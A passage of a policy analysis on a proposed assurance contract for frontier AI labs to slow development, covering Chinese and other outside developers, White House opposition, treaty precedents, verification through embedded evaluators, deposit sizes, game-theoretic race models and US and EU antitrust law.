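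A contract between companies doesn't bind their employees, and California, where most of the leading labs are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A researcher whose project stops has a reason to leave, and investors have a reason to back a new company that can go at full speed while the leaders can't. The new company would still need an enormous amount of computing power, and $2 billion is only 0.25% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing. But it could save some of that cost by using methods its founders learned at their old jobs.

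Signers could reduce the risk by moving researchers to safety work at the same pay. The contract could also require signers to impose the same rules on any new developer they invest in or rent computing power to.

### Would a slowdown give up the lead over China?

Chinese developers are the most important outsiders because of Kimi's position, and they would be hard to include. A Chinese company would almost certainly need Beijing's approval to sign. An American sponsor would also struggle to justify paying a Chinese developer $500 million because an American one had refused to sign.

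The case against slowing down while some developers stay outside is that the US would lose its lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that their advantage in computing power exists partly because of US export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Based on Raschka's figure for Kimi, it would take around three.

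Amodei thinks the US can slow down and stay ahead. ABC News quotes his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". That is plausible if the slowdown delays the US by less than its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

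In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a small lead in AI models is worth as much as Amodei assumes. He asks how such a lead would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. If he is right, American developers could safely lose more of their lead than the White House thinks.

Chinese developers might also lose little by joining. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that delay hurts laggards less, and applies this to Chinese developers. It compares their position to that of the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), when the Soviets were better off accepting a small American advantage than risking a race they could lose badly.

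The comparison is only partly right. When the US and the Soviet Union froze their arsenals under the 1972 SALT agreement, the Soviet Union had more long-range missile launchers and the US was ahead in bombers and warheads. A Chinese developer that is catching up quickly might prefer to wait until it is level. By signing, a US company would give up a lead, and its Chinese rival would give up the chance to take one.

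The US and Chinese governments have shown some signs that they can talk. They agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the US to use a dialogue with China that month to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder deal that would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country can build. Reporting incidents is much easier than slowing down, though, and no leading Chinese developer has publicly offered to slow down if its American rivals do.

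### Why the White House resists

President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown is China. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he wants to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and that he thinks winning would itself help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat.

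Trump also doesn't believe the warnings. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he told an audience by phone that robots would not take over the world. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as nearly alone in opposing government ground rules, in contrast even with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

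Trump objects to slowing down at all, whereas David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, objects to new regulation, if his words are taken literally. Sacks dared the labs to slow down on their own and suggested that fear of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack was part of their motive. Superville and Tang also report that he told the labs the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". One way to do that would be to sign a private contract.

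Trump's view matters more to a developer deciding whether to sign. In June, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, so developers know that it can hurt a company without passing a new law. The government has since accepted outside checks, and the companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But a developer can pass an audit without slowing down. The administration would more easily tolerate a contract that ended before a Chinese developer caught up than one that held American companies back for a fixed period.

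### What treaties can teach a sponsor

Many treaties bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them, which makes them assurance contracts without a failure bonus. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of them in 1986. It took effect on schedule in January 1989.

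The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The US had produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%. When the US rejected the treaty in 2001, the other industrialized countries accounted for only 64%, so the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia.

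Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. No single country had a veto under the protocol's threshold at first, but Russia gained one when the largest emitter left. The same could happen with a threshold based on computing power. In the example with five developers, if the one with 25% refused to sign, the other four would have exactly 75%, and each of them would have a veto.

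The American objection to Kyoto was similar to the current one about AI. President George W. Bush complained that the treaty exempted China and India, and the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that set no limits for developing countries.

Scott Barrett explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why international environmental treaties tend to attract few countries or achieve little. Suppose six countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 4 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all six cut, each gains 14 (24 − 10). If only three cut, those three gain 2 each (12 − 10) and the other three gain 12 each.

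The agreement includes at most three countries. If one of the three left, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. But a fourth country has no reason to join, because joining would reduce its gain from 12 to 6.

Requiring all six to sign solves this only if the countries would stick to the requirement. If they did, a country that refused would get 0. But the other five could gain 10 each by going ahead without it, so the refuser can predict that they will drop the requirement, which would give it 20 instead of 14. A failure bonus doesn't remove the five's incentive to go ahead, because they could collect the bonus and then sign a new agreement among themselves.

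A threat to abandon the agreement if one party stays out is more believable from AI developers than from countries cutting pollution. Those countries still benefit from their own cuts when a neighbour keeps polluting, but developers that slow down can lose their business to a rival that doesn't. If three signers would each lose 5 when the fourth races, they have no reason to slow down without it. This rivalry makes each developer's veto dangerous, but it also makes it harder for a developer to refuse to sign and still benefit from the others slowing down.

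In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice model countries that choose the threshold themselves. The countries settle on a threshold that leaves some of them out. Even those that don't intend to sign accept it, because they benefit from an agreement among the others. A sponsor should therefore be wary of a developer that argues for a lower threshold, since it may be planning to stay out.

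### Why trade measures mattered

Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing the restricted chemicals, and later products containing them, from countries outside it. Without the ban, factories could have moved to countries that hadn't joined. The ban also made staying out more expensive as more countries joined.

Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that refusing to trade with countries outside a treaty could tip them into joining. Suppose a country gains 5 by staying outside but loses 2 for each party that refuses to trade with it. It stays out if there are two parties, since it loses only 4, but joins if there are three, since it would lose 6. A treaty that takes effect only when three countries have ratified it would then attract the rest without further payment.

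The parties to the Montreal Protocol also set up a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' costs of complying. China and India, which had stayed out until then, joined within two years. In the terms of a dominant assurance contract, the fund was a success payment. Every country eventually ratified the protocol. The Kyoto Protocol had no trade measures against countries that stayed out, and Canada later withdrew from it without a penalty.

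The agreement against premature superintelligence proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on similar pressure. Its coalition would start with the US and China and add other countries over time. It would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations, and monitor those above 10²². Members could offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They could use export controls on chips, economic sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused, and might go further to disrupt a project close to superintelligence.

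Scher and colleagues propose an agreement between countries that is meant to last until superintelligence is safe to build, potentially for decades. No lead could be long enough to protect the countries that joined from those that didn't. They expect that even a pact between the US and China would fail in a couple of years without global enforcement, because the next closest developer would catch up. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their plan. A contract between companies can't impose sanctions or visa bans, but it can be useful for a few months without them.

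### Clauses that deal with outsiders

The simplest protection is an expiry clause that releases every signer when an outsider reaches a stated level. Suppose each signer gains 10 a year while the signers are ahead and loses 5 a year once an outsider has overtaken them. If an outsider overtakes them after three months, a one-year contract without the clause leaves each signer with a net loss of 1.25. With the clause, each signer gains 2.5 in the first three months and then goes back to racing. The signers also lose the value of their lead, which this example leaves out. That is a good reason to let the contract expire while the outsider is still some distance behind.

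Choosing the level is harder. Raschka's index scored Kimi at 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 368, so a contract might expire when an outsider reached 360. But an outsider that benefited from its rivals' slowdown would want to stay below 360 in public while it built something stronger in private. An open-weight developer can't hide the strength of a model it has released, but it can delay the release. The contract should also pay no bonus when it expires, or signers tired of waiting could profit by helping an outsider reach the level.

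A staged threshold makes the obligation heavier as more developers join. This invented example uses Amodei's waiting period.

| Developers that have signed | Wait after each new model |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI** | 30 days |
| **Those four and Meta** | 60 days |
| **Those five and the leading Chinese developers** | 90 days |

No developer outside the first four can block the contract entirely, but each can keep the wait from getting longer by refusing to sign. A light first stage could also make developers more willing to stay out. In Gerber and colleagues' experiment, students were less likely to join on the first attempt when there was a second. If Meta refused, it could race while the other four waited 30 days. The first stage should therefore be short enough that the four would accept it even if nobody else ever joined.

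Each stage could also involve a different kind of commitment. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. Chinese developers could agree to the ban years before they would accept a wait.

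The closest equivalent to Montreal's import ban would be a refusal to supply outsiders with chips or cloud services. It would work best against new companies, which have to rent their computing power. It would do little to Meta, which owns its data centres, and US export controls already restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Suppliers would also have to agree to lose sales, whereas countries that banned imports of ozone-damaging chemicals protected their own producers from foreign competition. Nvidia's chief executive also opposes the slowdown, so a sponsor would probably have to pay suppliers as well as developers, or persuade a government to impose the ban.

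## How would a breach be detected and punished?

A crowdfunding site collects backers' money as soon as a project reaches its target, so nobody can sign up and then fail to pay. Developers that sign a contract to slow down have only promised to do so, and they have to keep that promise for months. The failure bonus doesn't deter them from breaking it, because the sponsor owes no bonus once every developer has signed. In the earlier example with four developers, a signer that secretly goes back to racing gets 15 instead of 10 for as long as the other three don't notice.

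At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. But Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that remark. A slowdown can be enforced only if somebody notices a breach and the punishment outweighs what the developer gains by breaching.

### What somebody would have to check

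Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June essay on recursive self-improvement, compares a verified pause to arms control and concludes that an AI pause would be much harder to verify, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Governments did verify agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they needed decades to build the infrastructure and trust. How hard an AI agreement would be to verify depends on what the developers promise.

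Suppose the developers promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computation. An inspector would have to count the operations in each run, using the logs of the developer's data centres and the bills from any cloud company it rents from. Electricity use alone wouldn't reveal a breach, because chips draw power whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. As an invented example, 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A developer with a million such chips could hide that run by using a tenth of them for it while the rest served customers.

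A developer could hide a breach of the computing limit by splitting a training run into several smaller ones or renting chips under another company's name. The contract should therefore count all the computation that goes into a model, including any used to generate its training data. Even then, better training methods might let a developer build a stronger model without exceeding the limit.

A limit on automated AI research is hard even to define. Anthropic's own figures vary widely with the measure. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company also thinks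 is somewhat high. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. If a contract limited "the speed-up from AI" without saying how to measure it, each signer could choose the measure that suited it best.

A rule about who may use a model and when would be easier to check. An inspector could enforce the waiting period that Amodei proposes after each new model by looking through the records of who used the model and for what. Researchers could evade this rule too, by describing their work as product testing, using the model through an ordinary customer account, or working with a version saved just before training ended. The developer could also claim that training ended two weeks before it did.

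A promise not to release a model until outsiders have tested it is the easiest of these to check. Everyone can see when a model comes out, and the testers can say whether they had finished. A developer might give the testers a different version from the one it releases, but they could repeat some of their tests on the public model and compare the results. This promise also does the least to slow developers down, because a developer could use an unreleased model for research for months without breaking it.

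### What outside evaluators can see now

Some outsiders already have the kind of access an inspector would need. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares this access to an employee's and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

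OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR therefore has staff or agreements at two of the leading rivals. It has already examined four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. It is encouraging that Meta took part even though Zuckerberg sees no need for a coordinated slowdown.

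METR might be able to certify to OpenAI that Anthropic was keeping its word. It has at least shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

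OpenAI wouldn't get to see much of the evidence, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Those are the developers a certificate would have to convince. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. Rivals would have to take METR's word, much as investors rely on an accountant who has seen a company's books. That might be enough for a simple verdict of "complied" or "breached", especially if the same evaluator worked inside every signer.

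METR currently assesses risk and relies heavily on information that the company chooses to provide, but somebody looking for a secret training run has to assume that the company may be lying. Six people can't inspect every data centre, and an agreed scope could leave out the project that broke the contract. A contract would have to give the evaluators access to all of a signer's computing records and let them report a breach immediately. If a developer had a right to delay publication, as OpenAI does, it could keep racing while its rivals waited for the report.

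### Who decides whether there was a breach?

Developers and evaluators can disagree about whether a limit has been crossed even when nobody is hiding anything. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic put its research speed-up just below 2 but thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a contract had required every signer to slow down at a factor of 2, the parties would have been arguing over a few hundredths of a very uncertain estimate.

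Anthropic was right in its June essay that a pause needs a trigger, an end condition and an adjudicator. The simplest trigger is a date, such as 30 days after the last developer signs. A developer that thinks the danger is remote may be more willing to accept a trigger based on a test of dangerous capabilities, but it would then have a reason to dispute the result. The contract should therefore specify the test, the failing score and what happens if the result is unclear. If an unclear result doesn't trigger the pause, developers will have a strong incentive to produce one.

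A date is also the simplest way to end the slowdown. A developer that wants to race again will say the models are already safe, so "until the models are safe" would work less well as a condition, even though it sounds more sensible. One compromise would be a fixed period that the adjudicator could extend once, by a stated number of days.

As Felstead describes it, the shared auditor in *Coordinated Pausing* would both run the tests and trigger the pauses. Separating the two jobs might be safer. Evaluators could report what they found, and a small panel, paid in advance by the sponsor, could decide whether it amounted to a breach. The panel would have to see the redacted evidence and keep it secret. It would also have to rule within days, because a developer that had cheated could keep racing until the ruling.

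### Letting the others go back to racing

The obvious punishment is to release the other signers from the contract. Suppose the payoffs from the example with four developers build up evenly over a six-month contract, and it takes a month to discover a breach. A developer that cheats from the first day gets 2.5 in that month. Everyone then races and gets nothing more, so the developer ends up with 2.5 instead of the 10 it would have earned by complying.

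The threat is much weaker near the end of the contract. With one month left, a developer gets 2.5 by cheating and about 1.7 by complying, and nobody will find out until the contract is over. A developer does better by cheating whenever less than six weeks remain. The other developers can work this out, so they all expect the slowdown to collapse six weeks early. The same reasoning then applies to the six weeks before that, which have become the last six weeks of the slowdown.

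A slowdown with no fixed end date doesn't have this problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can keep pacing indefinitely, and each sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. If the danger is in the middle range, the threat of renewed racing can sustain pacing only when that delay is short enough.

The longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the danger. In the earlier example from this model, the middle range was an added disaster rate between 0.5 and 1. If that rate is constant, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators such as METR to shorten the delay.

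### How large a deposit would have to be

Builders often provide a performance bond, a guarantee that pays the client if they don't finish the job. Developers could do something similar by each leaving a deposit with a neutral bank, which would return it if they kept their promise. Let D be the deposit, q the chance that a breach comes to light, and G what the developer gains from it. If a court would uphold the forfeit, cheating doesn't pay as long as

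q × D > G.

To deter a breach worth $2 billion, the deposit has to exceed $4 billion if evaluators have a 50% chance of catching the breach, and $20 billion if they have a 10% chance. OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion in its current funding round.

Evaluators might also accuse an honest developer by mistake. If the chance of that is f, even a developer that complies expects to lose f × D, and the condition becomes (q − f) × D > G. The table assumes that a breach is worth $2 billion and that the chance of a mistake is 5%.

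| Chance of catching a breach | Smallest deposit if evaluators never make mistakes | Smallest deposit with a 5% chance of a mistake | What an honest signer then expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $118 million |
| **50%** | $4 billion | $4.4 billion | $222 million |
| **25%** | $8 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |
| **10%** | $20 billion | $40 billion | $2 billion |

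The expected loss in the bottom row is as large as the $2 billion that a developer gained from a joint slowdown in an earlier example, so an honest developer would have no reason to sign. When detection is this poor, the contract needs better evaluators rather than a larger deposit.

The deposit can be smaller if the contract also has an exit clause. In the six-month example, a developer that cheated throughout without anyone noticing would gain 5. If the others always notice within a month and go back to racing, the most it can gain is about 0.8, by cheating in the last month, so the deposit only has to cover that amount. If they notice within two weeks, the deposit can be about half that size. This calculation leaves out any lasting lead from cheating, which would raise the deposit needed.

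The bank should hold the deposit for six months after the contract ends, which would raise q. A developer trains a secret model in order to use it, and if it releases something suspiciously good three months after the contract ends, evaluators can go back and look at its records. Forfeited money should go to independent safety researchers, for example, and not to the sponsor or to the other signers, who would gain by accusing one another.

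Deposits can't deter a developer that believes secret racing would win it a decisive lead. If it valued that lead at $500 billion and had an even chance of escaping detection, the deposit would have to exceed $1 trillion, and Anthropic is worth about $1.4 trillion. Deposits therefore suit narrow promises, because a developer gains less by breaking them. Breaking a 60-day waiting period gains it a few weeks of faster research, whereas secretly training through a year-long halt might gain it the whole market.

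### Punishing only those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of an AI race to compare punishing every developer that races with punishing only those that signed a commitment and then raced. Developers meet in pairs and compete for a large prize over about 100 steps. In the main example, a developer that skips safety work saves a small cost and moves 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

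With that difference in speed, both developers do better by taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, imitation leads them to play safe even without rules. Between 33% and 78%, both would do better by playing safe, but imitation spreads the reckless strategy.

In the model, two developers can then agree beforehand to be safe, and the agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then cheats loses speed, while one that declines can take risks without punishment. If the cheat's partner does the punishing, the partner also loses some speed. In the version where the partner's loss is small, the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the partner from 1 to 0.7.

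When the risk was low, most developers declined to make the promise and raced, which was best for both. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy was to promise, comply and punish cheats. Cheating survived when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Punishing everyone who took risks, whether or not they had promised not to, could suppress racing even where racing was better for both. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, an arrangement closer to a bank holding deposits.

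This gives limited support to a contract that leaves non-signers alone. In the model, a reckless developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings but does no harm to a careful rival, so risk-taking by non-signers is a much smaller problem than it would be in reality. Han and colleagues also assume that every breach is detected.

### When faster detection makes things worse

*Racing to Ruin* drops that last kind of assumption. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. As long as either continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. When one stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. Each also suspects that its rival may be one that never stops. The danger is high enough that a sensible firm would stop if it knew its rival was stopping too.

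Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, sensible firms stop immediately in one equilibrium, and no firm ever stops in another. At high trust, two sensible firms may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls as trust rises.

Speeding up detection can do harm until detection becomes very fast. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to carry on until it sees that the other has stopped, and the sooner it would find out, the less it loses by waiting. If both wait for proof, neither stops. With very fast detection, a firm loses little by stopping first, because a sensible rival will soon notice and follow.

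The following results come from the paper's formulas and example parameters, assuming each firm sees only a 10% chance that its rival is sensible. A 10% chance can be enough because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. One unit of time is the average time before racing causes a disaster.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What sensible firms do in equilibrium |
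|---|---|
| **1.5 to 4 units** | Either both stop at once or both race forever |
| **0.83 to 1.5 units** | Both race forever |
| **Less than 0.83 units** | Both may still race forever, but the highest possible chance of this falls toward 20% as the delay shrinks |

Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June essay, summarizes the paper's lesson as "trust, but verify" and sees a parallel with nuclear arms control (Clark, in *Import AI 468*). In a contract, trust would also have to come first, because a slowdown that begins on an agreed date depends on everyone stopping together, and each signer may be tempted to wait for proof that the others have stopped. The firms in the paper's model have no deposits to lose. With a deposit at stake, a signer that kept racing on the first day to see what the others did would already be in breach, and the faster evaluators could detect this, the less it could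 gain by waiting.

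## Would antitrust law allow the contract, and would a court enforce it?

A contract between the leading US developers to hold back their models could easily be illegal under antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. It would then also be hard to enforce, because a developer that wanted to break the contract could argue in court that it was illegal.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

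Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as those between rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means a court won't consider the rivals' reasons.

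Agreements between rivals to limit output usually fall into the second group. Felstead warns in a 2025 paper that a coordinated pause would look like such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A court could still choose the rule of reason. Felstead notes that courts have chosen it when they had little experience of an arrangement, or when the product couldn't exist unless rivals cooperated. Football teams, for example, need common rules before they can play each other. AI developers can build models without one another's help, so they would have to rely on the arrangement being new.

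The risk also depends on the form of the promise. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, because Section 1 applies only to agreements, and no risk if the law requires the pause. A signed pausing agreement is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective, but one developer's failed test would still stop another from working. Even OpenAI's 2018 charter could raise antitrust problems, because OpenAI can stop competing with a rival on its own but can't start helping that rival without some kind of agreement.

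The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue the signers. Customers who win collect three times their loss. If the signers had a total of 100 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a jury decided that a six-month slowdown had made the service worth 10% less, the subscribers' loss would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion. The subscribers could collect all of it from one signer, which would have no right to make the others pay their share. A failure bonus wouldn't help, because it is paid only if too few developers sign for the contract to take effect. The sponsor would have to promise separately to cover the signers' damages.

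### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't justify an agreement not to compete by claiming that competition is harmful.

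Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't buying or selling anything. But the rule of reason is poorly suited to such risks, because courts applying it count only benefits to competition, such as better or cheaper products. Developers could argue that customers want models they can trust. It would be much harder to persuade a court to count the protection of people who have never used their products, which is the main reason to slow down.

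A developer's lawyers might advise against signing even if they expected to win, since the case could take years.

### What the sponsor and the payments add

Antitrust plaintiffs often struggle to prove that rivals made an agreement, but with a dominant assurance contract they could produce the document itself as proof. Felstead similarly argues that the commitments and checks that make any serious pause work are also evidence of an agreement.

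A unanimity threshold creates a further problem because customers can switch developers if one slows down, but not if all the leading ones do. The two federal agencies' old guidelines on collaboration presumed some joint projects lawful, such as those whose members held no more than 20% of the market. For research, the presumption applied if at least three independent efforts could substitute for the joint one. A contract that every leading developer has to sign would almost certainly fail both tests.

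Putting a sponsor between the developers wouldn't prevent a court from finding that they had agreed with one another. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded several toymakers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. They were willing to do so only if their rivals did the same, and the retailer passed assurances between them. The FTC found that the toymakers had in effect agreed with one another, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 2000. A sponsor whose contract takes effect only when every developer signs would be giving the same assurance in writing. Unlike a retailer protecting its own sales, a charity acting as sponsor would have nothing to gain commercially, but that would matter only if the court used the rule of reason.

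A success payment would be harder to defend than a failure bonus. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a brand-name drug maker could violate antitrust law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version, but it told courts to judge such deals under the rule of reason. A success payment would also reward a company for delay, although the sponsor wouldn't be a competitor trying to keep its prices high. Developers receive the failure bonus only if nobody has to slow down, but a plaintiff could still call it a bribe to join.

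If the contract failed, customers would have trouble showing they had lost anything. But an agreement can violate Section 1 before anyone acts on it, and the FTC has brought cases over mere invitations to collude. The failure bonus could cover the cost of an investigation.

Executives could still face prison, because violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act is a crime that carries up to ten years. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for offences such as secret price-fixing, and they would be unlikely to charge people who had told the Justice Department about the contract in advance. A sponsor should therefore disclose the contract to the government, even if it hides signatures from rivals until the deadline.

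### A testing standard or a limit on output

Suppose developers agree not to release any model until outsiders have tested whether it can help make weapons. A developer that builds a safe model sooner can release it sooner. If they instead agree that nobody may release a model for 60 days, a developer gains nothing during that time by being faster or safer than its rivals. Both agreements delay releases, but under the first, developers still compete, including to pass the test.

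The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, told the agencies that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and standard-setting some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and clearly linked to a particular risk.

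Fear of antitrust law may limit even how developers test each other's models. When OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that this fear may have been the reason.

Regulators have some cause for suspicion when rivals work together on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. The case shows that an agreement can draw an antitrust challenge even if it restrains only research, as Amodei's waiting period would.

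The table ranks some possible promises, roughly, from least to most risky.

| Promise | What developers could still compete on |
|---|---|
| **Have outsiders test each model before release** | Speed, quality, price and passing the test |
| **Stop similar work when a shared auditor finds a dangerous model** | Everything, until a model fails |
| **Wait 60 days before using a new model for research** | Sales, and research that doesn't use the new model |
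| **Stop training new models** | Sales of existing models |

Developers that sell in the European Union must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI development fits that description closely. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

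EU law allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions it needs and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits to society. Developers could cite that decision in support of a safety standard. A slowdown by all the leading developers would be less likely to leave enough competition.

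### The lawsuit over September's essay

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, and that they made it largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of rival labs endorsed it. They argue that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

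In their complaint, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They trace the alleged agreement to July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

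The evidence of an agreement looks thin. The executives praised a general idea in public without settling on a date or a speed, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that rivals behaving alike isn't enough to show that they agreed. A signed contract to slow down, by contrast, would supply proof of an agreement.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei's essay asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Both could be right, because developers can do a good deal without a waiver if they stick to testing and common standards. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But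 a waiver for conversations wouldn't cover a binding promise to slow down. Even if the administration agrees not to sue the companies, it can't stop customers or states from suing them.

The federal government doesn't seem inclined to grant AI companies an antitrust exemption. In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view within the administration, that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

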